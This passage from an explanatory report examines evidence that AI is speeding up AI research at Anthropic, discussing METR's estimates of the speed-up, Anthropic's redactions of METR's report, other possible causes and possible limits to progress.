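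That result depends on which models and methods go into the calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

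The newer, unreleased models also make it less likely that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that explanation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But a year of data is too little to tell whether the pace has settled at a faster rate or is still rising.

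Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

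The benchmarks are limited to tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

### Is AI the cause?

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Scores jumped when these models arrived, and the models have since improved two to three times as fast as others. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration by finding a better training method.

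CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. Ramez Naam's estimate that AI feedback is still weak would be compatible with 1.2 but hard to reconcile with 1.8. Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace could still be right. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models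 had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

AI helped mostly by assisting people. METR found some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, but said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The speed-up at Anthropic therefore shows what human researchers can do with very capable assistants, and is much weaker evidence about what a large workforce of AIs with average research ability could do without human researchers.

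METR saw no evidence that shortages of chips, data or new algorithms would stop progress over the next year. It is not confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation. In its letter of 30 November, AISI warned that AI research could speed up considerably in 2027, but listed things that might slow it down, including shortages of compute and training data and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results on its own. Both NeurIPS projects ran into a similar problem with interpreting results.
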